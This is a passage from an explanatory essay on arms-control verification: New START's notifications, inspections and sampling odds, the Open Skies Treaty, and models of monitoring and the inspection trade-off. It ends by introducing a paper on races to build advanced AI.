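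Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. *New START at a Glance* (2026), by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, lists the limits as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The treaty also changed the method of counting, so that the two countries now counted the warheads actually on each missile. In the example above, the count would be 240. This is a better measure of the force, but satellites cannot provide it, so the Americans could learn the number only from a Russian declaration and check it only by inspecting the missiles in person.

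The negotiators relaxed other rules. New START did not restrict new types of missile, so the parties needed less telemetry, and each shared it for at most five tests a year. The permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, which START I had continued, also ended. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, George W. Bush's administration had agreed to give it up, and Russia later refused to restore it. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the regime as cheaper and less complex than its predecessor. Whether it was also weaker depends on how well the remaining parts worked together.

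### Following one missile

Under New START, every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier, which stayed with it and appeared in the records. These identifiers made it possible to track a single weapon on paper from the factory to its launcher to its destruction.

Russia had to notify the United States at least 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled ICBM left the Votkinsk plant, which gave the Americans time to point a satellite at the plant and the railway. Russia sent another notification when the missile arrived at its destination, and more when it moved again or went into a launcher. The two countries exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year, or five to six a day.

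Every six months each side also handed over a complete database of the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers. The recipient could check it against the previous database and the notifications received since. If a base had 27 missiles in March, and later notifications reported four arrivals and two departures, the September database had to list 29. A total of 31 would mean that the other side had forgotten to send two notifications or was hiding something, and the Americans could ask for an explanation.

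| What Russia reported | What the Americans could compare it with |
|---|---|
| A missile is about to leave the factory | Satellite pictures of the plant and the railway |
| The missile has reached a base | The earlier notice, and pictures of the base |
| It is now in a launcher | The declared total of deployed missiles |
| The complete database, twice a year | Every notification since the last one, and the American count of launchers |
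| The number of warheads on each missile at a base | A count on a missile chosen by the inspectors |

Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year to check the data it had received against the weapons the other country held. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots that held only non-deployed weapons.

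On a Type One inspection of a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them. As at Votkinsk, they learned only the number that the treaty limited. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that no earlier arms-control treaty had required a country to declare the warheads on each missile or bomber.

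The treaty also renewed the promise not to interfere with satellites. Without that promise, much of the system would have failed, because the United States needed to watch the railway by satellite to check Russian notifications against independent evidence.

A Russian officer who wanted to hide an extra missile would have had to get it out of Votkinsk unreported and undetected by satellites, keep it away from any base that inspectors might visit, and leave it out of every later database. Each step was possible, but one mistake could have exposed the rest. The treaty also made a hidden missile less useful by limiting non-deployed launchers and banning systems for rapidly reloading them, which would have left few places to fire it from.

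### How much a few inspections can catch

Eighteen inspections a year is not many for a force of several hundred missiles. Whether that is enough depends on how much a country that cheated would need to hide.

Take a list of 50 declared missiles, five of which carry more warheads than the list says. Inspectors check ten at random. There are C(50,10), or about 10.3 billion, ways to choose ten missiles from 50. In C(45,10) of them, about 3.2 billion, all ten come from the 45 honest entries and the inspectors find nothing. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

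1 − C(45,10) / C(50,10) = 1 − 0.31 = 0.69

or about 69 per cent.

| False entries among 50 | Chance that ten random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

A government could probably hide one false entry for a while, but one overloaded missile is hardly worth the risk of discovery. If it cheats on enough missiles to matter, it will probably be caught. Its chance of escaping detection also falls over time. If five false entries stay in place and inspectors draw a fresh sample of ten each year, that chance is 31 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 3 per cent after three.

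The length of the list matters little if the share of false entries stays the same. With 40 false declarations among 400 missiles, ten checks have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one, nearly the same as with five in 50. With only five false entries among 400, the chance drops to 12 per cent. But if each of those five missiles carried two extra warheads, the cheating side would gain ten warheads above the permitted 1,550. The Union of Concerned Scientists likewise considered the size of the breach when it judged that the United States could detect any "militarily significant" breach by Russia's mobile missile forces.

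The calculation assumes that a check always exposes a false entry and that inspectors choose bases at random. Real inspectors chose bases using satellite pictures and past notifications, so they could have done better than chance. But each inspection let them count the warheads on only one missile at one base, and the hosts might have tried to correct a false load before the inspectors arrived.

A more serious limitation is that sampling tests only what is on the list. If Russia had kept ten missiles in an undeclared tunnel, checking all 50 declared ones would have found nothing wrong. Only the factory notices, the satellites or a human source could have revealed the tunnel. The two countries therefore needed both inspections, which were good at finding false entries, and satellites, which were better at finding missing ones.

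### Warheads outside the count

New START did not track warheads after they were removed from missiles, and the Arms Control Association notes that START I had not either. A country could remove warheads to meet the limit, store them and put them back later. For example, a force of 400 missiles that each carried one warhead but had room for three could take another 800 from storage. Inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing a large reloading, but only after it had begun, and the declarations did not include how many spare warheads the other side had.

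The rule for bombers was even looser, counting each heavy bomber as one warhead although it might carry 16 to 20. Sixty bombers therefore added 60 to the total but could have carried 960 to 1,200 warheads. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count, and the negotiators chose the number one arbitrarily.

The treaty also did not cover short-range nuclear weapons. Russia has many more of them than the United States, and no treaty has required either country to declare them.

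These gaps were large. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the American nuclear-risk group NTI, puts the world total at roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. Together the two limits of 1,550 covered 3,100 of them, or about a quarter, and most of the rest were also American and Russian. Warheads are harder to track than launchers, which are large and hard to hide, because a warhead can be kept in any guarded bunker. Counting stored warheads would also have meant letting inspectors into some of the most secret places in either country, which both governments had reasons to resist.

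China has never joined a treaty limiting its long-range nuclear weapons, so analysts who photographed its new silo fields had no Chinese figure to compare with their count.

### Suspension and expiry

The two countries halted inspections by mutual agreement in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The rest of the exchange continued, even after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Both governments published new totals on 1 March 2022 and kept exchanging notifications, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

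The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024) records that in August 2022 Russia blocked American attempts to restart inspections, and in November it postponed a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which settles disputes under the treaty. In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in violation. On 21 February Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine.

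When Russia suspended New START, it said it would still respect the treaty's limits on weapons, but it stopped sending notifications, database updates and telemetry (State Department, 2025). The United States called the suspension legally invalid because the treaty did not provide for one. It responded by withholding its own notifications, database and telemetry, and by refusing to admit Russian inspectors. *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (State Department, 2023) describes these steps as lawful responses to Russia's actions.

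The following years gave a clear indication of the exchange's value. The Americans could still count silos and submarines by satellite, as they had since the 1960s, and the State Department reported no sign that Russia had broken out of the treaty's main limits. But they could no longer check what was on the missiles, and in three annual reports in a row the State Department said it could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the limit on warheads.

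The lack of inspections does not show that Russia added warheads, and treating it as evidence of cheating would have been threat inflation. An impartial reader of the reports would have become less certain about the number of warheads but would not necessarily have raised the estimate. Still, an official who wanted to plan for the worst could justify doing so more easily than in 2019.

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty expired. The offer did not include restoring the data exchange or the inspections, so each side would have had to rely on its own intelligence even if Washington had accepted. President Trump at first said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States gave no formal reply. In January 2026 he told *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires", and said he wanted a better agreement that included China.

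New START expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had used the one extension it allowed in 2021, so extending it again would have required a new agreement. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. *The End of New START and What's Next?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 12 February that Moscow would respect the old limits for as long as Washington did. Neither arrangement required the governments to report anything, so they could not show that they were complying.

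If there was a handshake deal, the talks meant to accompany it made no progress. In August, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), cited a source who said there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. On 28 September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and technical (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

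Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) points out that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins in arms control. He may have dropped the condition, or he may simply not have mentioned it. The declaration contained no reductions and no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026), and it did not restore the data exchange.

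## Open Skies: photography by invitation

In March 1992 the members of NATO and of the recently dissolved Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Open Skies Treaty. It allowed them to photograph one another's territory from aircraft, so even countries without satellites could check a rival's declarations from above. The idea was almost 37 years old by then.

### Eisenhower's offer

President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies on 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva with the Soviet Union, Britain and France. In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), he suggested that the Americans and the Soviets exchange "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other take any aerial photographs they chose. He acknowledged that nobody had yet found a way to be certain that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons, so he wanted to start with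 inspection and reduce weapons later.

The offer was partly a test of whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. Boulden's *Open Skies* (1990) traces it to a panel of experts who met at the Quantico marine base in Virginia and expected the American military lead to shrink over the next five years. If Moscow was not serious, the United States could spend heavily to keep its lead. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles hesitated until he saw that the proposal would be dramatic and carried no risk for the United States.

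Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, said at the meeting that the idea seemed to have merit. At the buffet afterwards, Khrushchev told Eisenhower that he disagreed. Charles Bohlen, an American ambassador who was present, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative" in his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev argued that the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information that each side's spies already had, while leaving every weapon in place. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet war hero, that he would have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower recalled in his memoirs, which Boulden quotes, that Khrushchev called the plan a "bald espionage plot".

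The Americans would have learned far more than the Soviets from Open Skies, even though both countries would formally have made the same concessions. The Soviets could already learn a great deal about American forces because American society was open, whereas the Americans knew little about Soviet forces. McGeorge Bundy, later the national security adviser to two presidents, called the proposal "unbalanced" and found no evidence that anyone had considered offering Moscow something in return. Bulganin also objected that the proposal left out American bases in other countries.

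The Soviets also had a weakness to hide. That month they had flown the same bombers past a reviewing stand more than once, and American flights over their airfields could have exposed the trick a year before the U-2 did. The physicist Edward Teller later wrote in *A Proposed "Open Skies" Policy* (1976) that the Soviet Union had been "grossly inferior" in 1955 and that its leaders did not want this publicised.

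Khrushchev also suspected propaganda. Eisenhower told him, "Take me up on my proposal", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Eisenhower seems to have meant it, since he told his advisers a week later to keep pressing the plan even if it meant accepting some Soviet inspection proposals.

In August, Bulganin argued that both countries were so large that they could conceal anything from aerial cameras. This argument was hard to reconcile with the charge of espionage, because flights that found nothing would have been useless to spies. Some American experts partly shared his doubt. Boulden quotes one who compared finding a finished underground missile site to spotting manhole covers from 50,000 feet.

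The two sides then looked for a smaller area to start with. In November 1956 the Soviets said they would consider flights up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two alliances in Europe. In April 1957 they proposed another zone in the Far East, with 7,129,000 square kilometres of Soviet territory and 7,063,000 of American territory. But equal areas could contain very different numbers of bases. When the Americans suggested the Arctic, the Soviets first replied that flights over such barren country would reveal nothing useful. In May 1958 they vetoed an Arctic plan that the other ten members of the UN Security Council supported.

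By then, Eisenhower was sending U-2s over the Soviet Union without permission. The aircraft was already under development when he made the Open Skies offer at Geneva, but Boulden found no evidence that he made it to give the flights a legal basis.

### What the cameras could show

President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in May 1989. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* dismissed his ideas as "offers from the past". Soviet negotiators at first wanted all flights over their country to use Soviet aircraft and crews, and they wanted each alliance to accept only about 30 flights a year, while NATO suggested about 150. The Soviets agreed to open their whole territory only in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved.

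The negotiators also had to decide how much the cameras could reveal. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993), NATO originally wanted to allow any kind of imaging sensor and to share the results only within each alliance. The East Europeans insisted that everyone have access to equally good equipment. Since the United States would not export its most advanced sensors, their demand limited the sensors anyone could use.

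| Sensor | Finest ground resolution allowed | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Film camera | 30 centimetres | The difference between a tank and a truck |
| Video camera | 30 centimetres | The same over a narrower area, including from below low cloud |
| Infrared scanner | 50 centimetres | Differences in heat |
| Radar | 3 metres | Very large equipment and buildings |

The film standard let observers count armoured vehicles but not distinguish one model of tank from another. The Soviets had resisted a 30-centimetre infrared scanner because they thought it could help an enemy plan an attack. The treaty banned all equipment for intercepting signals.

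With the sensor limits fixed, each country could work out what a foreign aircraft could record. This undermined NATO's earlier argument that sharing the images would help the other side learn what to hide, so all parties gained the right to buy the images from any flight.

A camera records finer detail from lower down. One that resolves 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres will resolve roughly 15 from 1,500. The treaty therefore limited the camera and also set a minimum height for using each sensor, and the host could prohibit the sensor's use below that height.

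### From notice to photographs

If Germany wanted to fly over Russia under the Open Skies Treaty and planned to land there at noon on a Thursday, it had to notify Russia by noon on Monday. Russia then had 24 hours to acknowledge the request and say whether Germany could use its own aircraft or had to use a Russian one (Arms Control Association, *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, 2021).

The Germans had to submit their route at least 24 hours before the flight. Russia had four hours to review it and could request changes only for safety or logistical reasons. If the Germans filed the route on landing, they could take off at noon on Friday. They had to finish by noon on Monday. Russia would have had four days' notice of the flight but only one day's notice of the route. One day was enough to drive a few vehicles into a shed, but not to conceal a large base.

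Before take-off, Russian experts could inspect the aircraft and its certified sensors and demand a demonstration flight of up to two hours. During the mission, Russian monitors flew with the German crew, who could not transmit the data they collected. The crew sealed the data after the flight, and Russia received a copy.

Each country had to accept a yearly quota of flights, based loosely on its size. Russia and Belarus together had a quota of 42, as did the United States. Ukraine's was 12 and Portugal's was two, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty. No country could make more flights than it had to accept, or use more than half of another country's quota. The United States could therefore make at most 21 flights a year over Russia and Belarus.

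The treaty's rules were the same for every member, but most wanted to observe Russia. The first allocation assigned 28 flights over Russia and Belarus and only four over the United States, all four by Russia and Belarus. No NATO member asked to fly over another.

The treaty entered into force on 1 January 2002, and Russia made the first flight that August. By 2019 the parties, which eventually numbered 34, had made more than 1,500 flights, an average of over 80 a year.

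### Evidence that both sides hold

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expected the United States to learn little new from the flights, at least at first. The chief American negotiator said that the main beneficiaries would be countries without satellites. Many European governments, for example, wanted to count armoured vehicles east of the Urals. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks and other heavy weapons but did not cover that region, so its inspectors could not count them there. By buying images from other countries' flights, these governments could see much more than their own flight quotas allowed.

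The photographs were also easier to use in an argument. A government that uses a secret source to accuse a rival may have to reveal that source to prove its case, a problem Perry discussed in 1977.

Teller had proposed a different remedy in 1976. He wanted the United States to publish samples of its satellite photographs, list all the others and release them on request. The government could keep its interpretations secret. Pictures used to check the SALT agreements would come out early, so that people could settle disputes with "more facts and fewer rumors". Anyone who thought the samples were misleading could ask for more.

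A committee appointed by President Johnson had considered a similar idea in 1966 and advised against it. According to Teller, one argument against publication was that the Soviets might try to hide their inferiority with new claims about their weapons, and the Americans would respond by building more weapons. Khrushchev's boasts had shown this concern was reasonable. Nixon rejected an open policy in 1972, and the government did not adopt Teller's version either.

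Open Skies had an advantage over Teller's plan, because Moscow could have dismissed published American satellite pictures as fakes. If a German aircraft photographed tanks in Russia, Russian officers were on board and the Russian government had the same pictures. Russia could still say the tanks were there for an exercise, but it could hardly deny that they were there. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expected American officials to use such images in diplomatic meetings, and sometimes in public, because the images did not come from sensitive sources.

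Commercial satellites have since reduced some of the value of Open Skies flights. The researchers who found the Chinese silos in 2021 did not need a treaty or a government satellite, and anyone could examine the same pictures. Unlike an Open Skies flight, however, a commercial satellite takes its pictures without a witness from the country being photographed.

The treaty also allowed extra flights outside the quotas in a crisis, if the observed country consented. Negotiators were mainly thinking of a government that wanted to know whether a neighbour was massing troops. Parties made such flights over Ukraine during its conflict with Russia in 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*. Ukraine had good reason to agree, because foreign observers could report independently on events there. The flights were less useful for watching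 a country that was preparing an attack, because it could refuse them, although other parties could still use their ordinary quotas over Russia. Ukrinform's *Ukraine to continue to participate in Treaty on Open Skies* reports that the Ukrainian foreign ministry later called aerial monitoring and the exchange of information with partners an important source for assessing the military situation.

### The American and Russian withdrawals

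In May 2020 the Trump administration gave six months' notice that it would leave the treaty. Its main complaint was that Russia was not letting observers fly everywhere. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists Russian restrictions on flights near the Georgian border and over Chechnya, Moscow, and Kaliningrad, a piece of Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.

The restriction near Georgia came from a dispute about borders. The treaty prohibited flights within 10 kilometres of a country that was not a party. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia claimed that the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia were independent states. Neither had joined the treaty, so from 2010 Russia refused to allow flights along its border with them. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, notes that the United States and other parties rejected this interpretation. These countries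 still considered the regions part of Georgia, which was a party, and accepting Russia's reason would have implied recognising them as independent.

Russia denied breaking the treaty and said that the Americans were presenting normal operational decisions as violations. The American complaint about Georgia had substance, but leaving the treaty was a poor remedy. Russia had closed or restricted parts of its territory to observation flights, and by leaving, the United States gave up its right to fly over any of it.

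The administration also said that Russia had "weaponized" the treaty to target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe, according to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). This was possible. The Senate committee had warned in 1993 that some flights could supply radar data useful for targeting. But the committee also noted that Russia already had imaging satellites and would learn something new from only some of the sensors. American monitors were on board, and the United States received a copy of everything the Russians recorded.

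The flights also largely duplicated what American satellites could do, which was a reasonable argument that they had limited value to the United States. But American officials had known this when they negotiated the treaty, which they wanted partly for the benefit of countries without satellites. According to Hamburg researchers quoted in The Moscow Times (2021), most European NATO allies still had no reconnaissance satellites in 2021. Their governments had asked the United States to stay in the treaty.

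The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia. The Fulcrum recounts that Russia announced in January 2021 that it would leave too, arguing that the remaining parties could not guarantee to keep their pictures from Washington. The concern was legitimate, because a promise not to pass on a photograph is almost impossible to check. But by leaving, Russia also gave up the right to fly over Europe, including the American bases there.

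The Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin the treaty. Putin signed the withdrawal law in June. Rammer's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (2021) reports Russia's argument that the American exit had "seriously upset the balance of interests". Russia left on 18 December 2021, about ten weeks before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The treaty still has 32 parties, but none of them can use it to fly over Russia or the United States, as SIPRI points out. They can still observe countries such as Ukraine, Georgia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Bosnia chaired the treaty's fifth review conference in Vienna in October 2025 (Karimkhanov's *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna*, 2025). Belarus, which used to share its quota with Russia, told the conference it intended to remain a party (BelTA's *MFA*, 2025).

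## When more information calms a race and when it does not

Satellites, treaty databases and Open Skies flights gave governments better figures about their rivals. Whether better figures lead a government to buy fewer weapons depends partly on the figures themselves and partly on how the government was planning before it had them.

### Arming against the top of an estimate

Suppose a planner wants 100 of his missiles to survive a surprise attack, and assumes for simplicity that each enemy missile would destroy one of his. His intelligence officers estimate the enemy has between 10 and 250 missiles. If he plans against the highest figure, he needs 350. If photographs then narrow the range to between 10 and 25, the American estimate of September 1961, he needs only 125.

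Now suppose the enemy turns out to have 240 missiles. The planner who feared 250 can still cut his requirement from 350 to 340. A colleague who planned against the middle of the range, 130, must raise his from 230 to 340. Better information can never raise the requirement of someone who plans against the top of the range, if the original range included the true number.

An estimated range does not always include the true number, and information increases arming when the truth is worse than the worst a planner had feared. The top of the October 1964 forecast was 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970, but there were 1,371. By the same arithmetic, a planner who had armed against 700 would have wanted 671 more missiles once he learned the true number.

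American officials did plan roughly in this way. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), Secretary of Defense McNamara said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, although he thought 400 of them, if delivered, could destroy half of Soviet industry and over a third of the population. Some of the extra weapons were there in case the Soviets struck first.

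Defense planners could prepare for worse threats than the intelligence agencies projected. In *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a memorandum on strategic forces for the fiscal years 1967 to 1971, McNamara paid special attention to threats "over and above" those in the latest National Intelligence Estimates. If a planner adds his own margin to an estimate, a more accurate estimate may not change his order much. But McNamara recommended spending only $27.3 billion over the five years, while the armed services had asked for $50.5 billion. He evidently found some of the worst cases implausible, or too expensive to insure against.

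The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* states that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a possible first-strike threat, just as Americans saw theirs. McNamara thought this was why the Soviets were putting a new ICBM, the SS-11, in hardened and dispersed silos, and he wanted American planning to allow for such reactions.

A simple calculation shows how much these reactions can matter. Two planners each want 100 missiles to survive an enemy attack, and each missile destroys half an enemy missile on average. If both know the other's force exactly, each needs 100 missiles plus half the other's total, and both can stop at 200. If each overestimates the other's force by 50 per cent, they keep building until each has 400, twice as many as with accurate information.

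Accurate information does not always stop an arms race. Suppose each missile can destroy one enemy missile, and each planner wants 100 missiles left after an attack. Each side then needs 100 more missiles than the other has, so they can never both have enough. MIRVs made this worse because one missile could threaten several silos. To stop building, the two sides then need either an agreement or weapons that are harder to destroy.

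### A deal without inspectors

Two states that agree not to arm could keep the existing balance between them and save money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom make such agreements. The usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete in their view because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in.

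The model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each period the watching state either makes an offer on the issues in dispute or takes some costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If the arming state accepts the offer, it decides whether to invest secretly in weapons. If the investment fails, the watching state may or may not detect it. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, and the arming state can demand more.

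Without inspectors, a deal is possible only if

d[l + t(1 − l)]S ≥ −k + dl(W − V)

where

- d is the discount factor, the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now;
- l is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period;
- t is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not succeeded;
- S is the surplus, the amount that a deal saves the two states between them;
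- k is the cost of the attempt;
- W is the value of the arming state's position once it has armed;
- V is the value of its position if the other side catches and punishes it.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the arming state's expected gain from success minus the cost of the attempt. The left side is its expected loss from cheating. The watching state can offer the arming state up to the whole surplus as a reward for honesty, and will withdraw the reward if it detects an attempt or if the attempt succeeds.

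Take d = 0.9, l = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 1, W = 7 and V = 3. The temptation is

−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 3) = 0.62

and the expected loss is

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8t) = 0.18 + 0.72t

so t must be at least 0.44 / 0.72, or about 0.61. If spies and satellites would detect a secret programme 61 per cent of the time, the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

The required detection rate is sensitive to how quickly the state can arm. The watching state needs to detect only 40 per cent of attempts if the chance of success in one period is 15 per cent instead of 20, but 85 per cent of attempts if the chance is 25 per cent. Above about 28 per cent, even certain detection is not enough in this example, because too many attempts succeed before the watching state can react. Coe and Vaynman rule this out by assuming that each period is so short that little arming can happen in one. The assumption is reasonable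 for battleships, which take years to build, but less so for a weapon that a state could finish before its rival had time to respond.

The required detection rate also depends on the value of being armed. If that value is 8 instead of 7, the rate rises from 61 to 86 per cent. This is why a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, since one secret bomb matters far more when the other side has none.

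### When inspectors reveal too much

If satellites and spies cannot detect enough, the arming state can allow inspections. In the model, inspections would always solve the problem if they revealed only whether the state was arming. But an inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns where the base is, how well guarded it is and what else it contains. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off, because access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal information a rival can exploit.

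A deal with inspectors must therefore meet a second condition. Let X be what the watching state could get by attacking or building up its own forces with the help of what the inspectors had learned. The deal must satisfy

1 + dX − k + d[lW + (1 − l)V] ≤ 1/(1 − d)

In this formula, V is the arming state's value if it shuts the inspectors out. The left side combines what the watching state could get by exploiting the inspections with what the arming state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If together these exceed everything there is to share, no division of the gains will keep both states in the deal.

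With the same numbers, the total to share is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the condition becomes

0.9X + 4.32 ≤ 10

so X can be at most about 6.31. Without inspections the watching state's position was worth 6, since the total of 10 less the surplus of 1 and the arming state's 3 leaves 6. The inspections can therefore improve its military position by no more than 0.31.

The leaked information also makes it harder to meet the detection requirement. The watching state now has a better alternative to the deal, so it will offer the other state less for honest compliance, which makes cheating more attractive. The table shows the calculation, which assumes that the other state loses whatever the watching state gains from the inspections.

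| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Military gain to the watching state | Detection needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 40% | 0 | 61% | The arming state would cheat |
| Inspectors see little except the banned weapon | 70% | 0.2 | 66% | A deal is possible |
| Inspectors also see other forces | 70% | 0.5 | 74% | Both conditions fail |
| Inspectors go anywhere | 95% | 0.8 | 81% | Cheating is unattractive, but the inspections are unsafe |

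In the third row, tighter restrictions on inspectors would make inspections safer but catch less cheating, while wider access would do the opposite. The two states need a different method of inspection, like the sensor at Votkinsk that could identify a banned missile without exposing a permitted one.

Officials recognised the problem long before anyone modelled it. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA estimate that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide forces but would also expose more American secrets. Their appendix adds that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident Moscow would refuse. When both states can arm in their model, there is no deal if the trade-off is too severe for either one.

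The risk that inspectors will see unrelated military secrets depends on what is near the things they need to check. An inspector can check a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs at a few large plants, but would have to enter many military bases to check that nobody was turning the material into weapons. Inspections are also less risky for a country whose press already reports most of what an inspector might see. A neutral organisation could inspect and report only whether the state was complying, if both sides trusted it to keep everything else secret.

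*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article that extends the theory to new technology, adds that the inspected state needs to know what the other side has recorded. Its officials can confiscate an inspector's notes but cannot check what the inspector remembers. They can, however, agree on the direction and resolution of a fixed camera, so an old, well-understood camera may be more acceptable than a better one whose capabilities are secret.

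### Iraq's palaces

Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s although it had little left to hide. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. Both governments would have been better off if Iraq had proved that the programmes were suspended and the United States had then lifted the sanctions and not invaded in 2003.

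Spying alone could not have supported such a deal. Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and outsiders discovered most of its biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

But the inspections threatened Saddam personally. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Inspectors had to search his palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his safety. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to his security.

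Senior American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq's weapons programmes were continuing, almost entirely because they presumed Iraq was good at hiding things. Their predecessors had reasoned in much the same way about Soviet missile sites in 1960.

Other scholars argue that no inspection could prove that Iraq had nothing. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every suspicious site continuously, and that the Iraq Survey Group settled the question at modest cost when it searched the country after the invasion. But Saddam's government had already fallen by then. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. This assumes that Washington's hostility to Saddam was largely about the weapons. If American leaders wanted to remove him anyway, full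 inspections might not have saved him. The evidence that he feared the inspectors as spies is much stronger than the evidence that a deal was available.

### Warships and aircraft between the wars

The Washington and London naval treaties, which the great powers signed between the world wars, limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships. Although the treaties had no provision for inspectors, they suppressed naval competition until the mid-1930s. A battleship was enormous, took years to build and usually stood in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could report on it in time for other countries to respond. A navy might conceal a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty thought "large excess would be readily detected".

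The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up trained men in an emergency. Governments would have needed inspectors to check any limit, and the British refused to admit them. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. If France discovered how weak Britain was, it might stop relying on the British promise to defend it against Germany.

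Britain, like Khrushchev in 1955, had a weakness to hide. An inspection that found fewer weapons than a rival expected could have reduced the rival's fear, but the inspected government would have lost the benefit of seeming stronger than it was. Governments therefore cannot always be expected to correct exaggerated estimates of their own forces.

Coe and Vaynman found little support in the British and American records they examined for the alternative explanation that governments limited battleships because they considered them offensive weapons, and the negotiators could not agree on which weapons were offensive. Civilian use seems to have mattered more. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that nearly all technology has some civilian use, and that this obstructs arms control mainly by affecting what states can find out about each other.

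Coe and Vaynman's three sets of cases, Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. The model assumes that a state would certainly arm without a deal and that its rival knows this. It is therefore a better guide to whether states can agree on a limit than to what happens when one overestimates the other.

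### Learning how close a rival is

In a race to invent something, a state may want to know how far its rival has got, as well as how many weapons it has. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how this knowledge affects safety when several teams compete to build the first powerful artificial intelligence. They note that the model also applies to other technologies.

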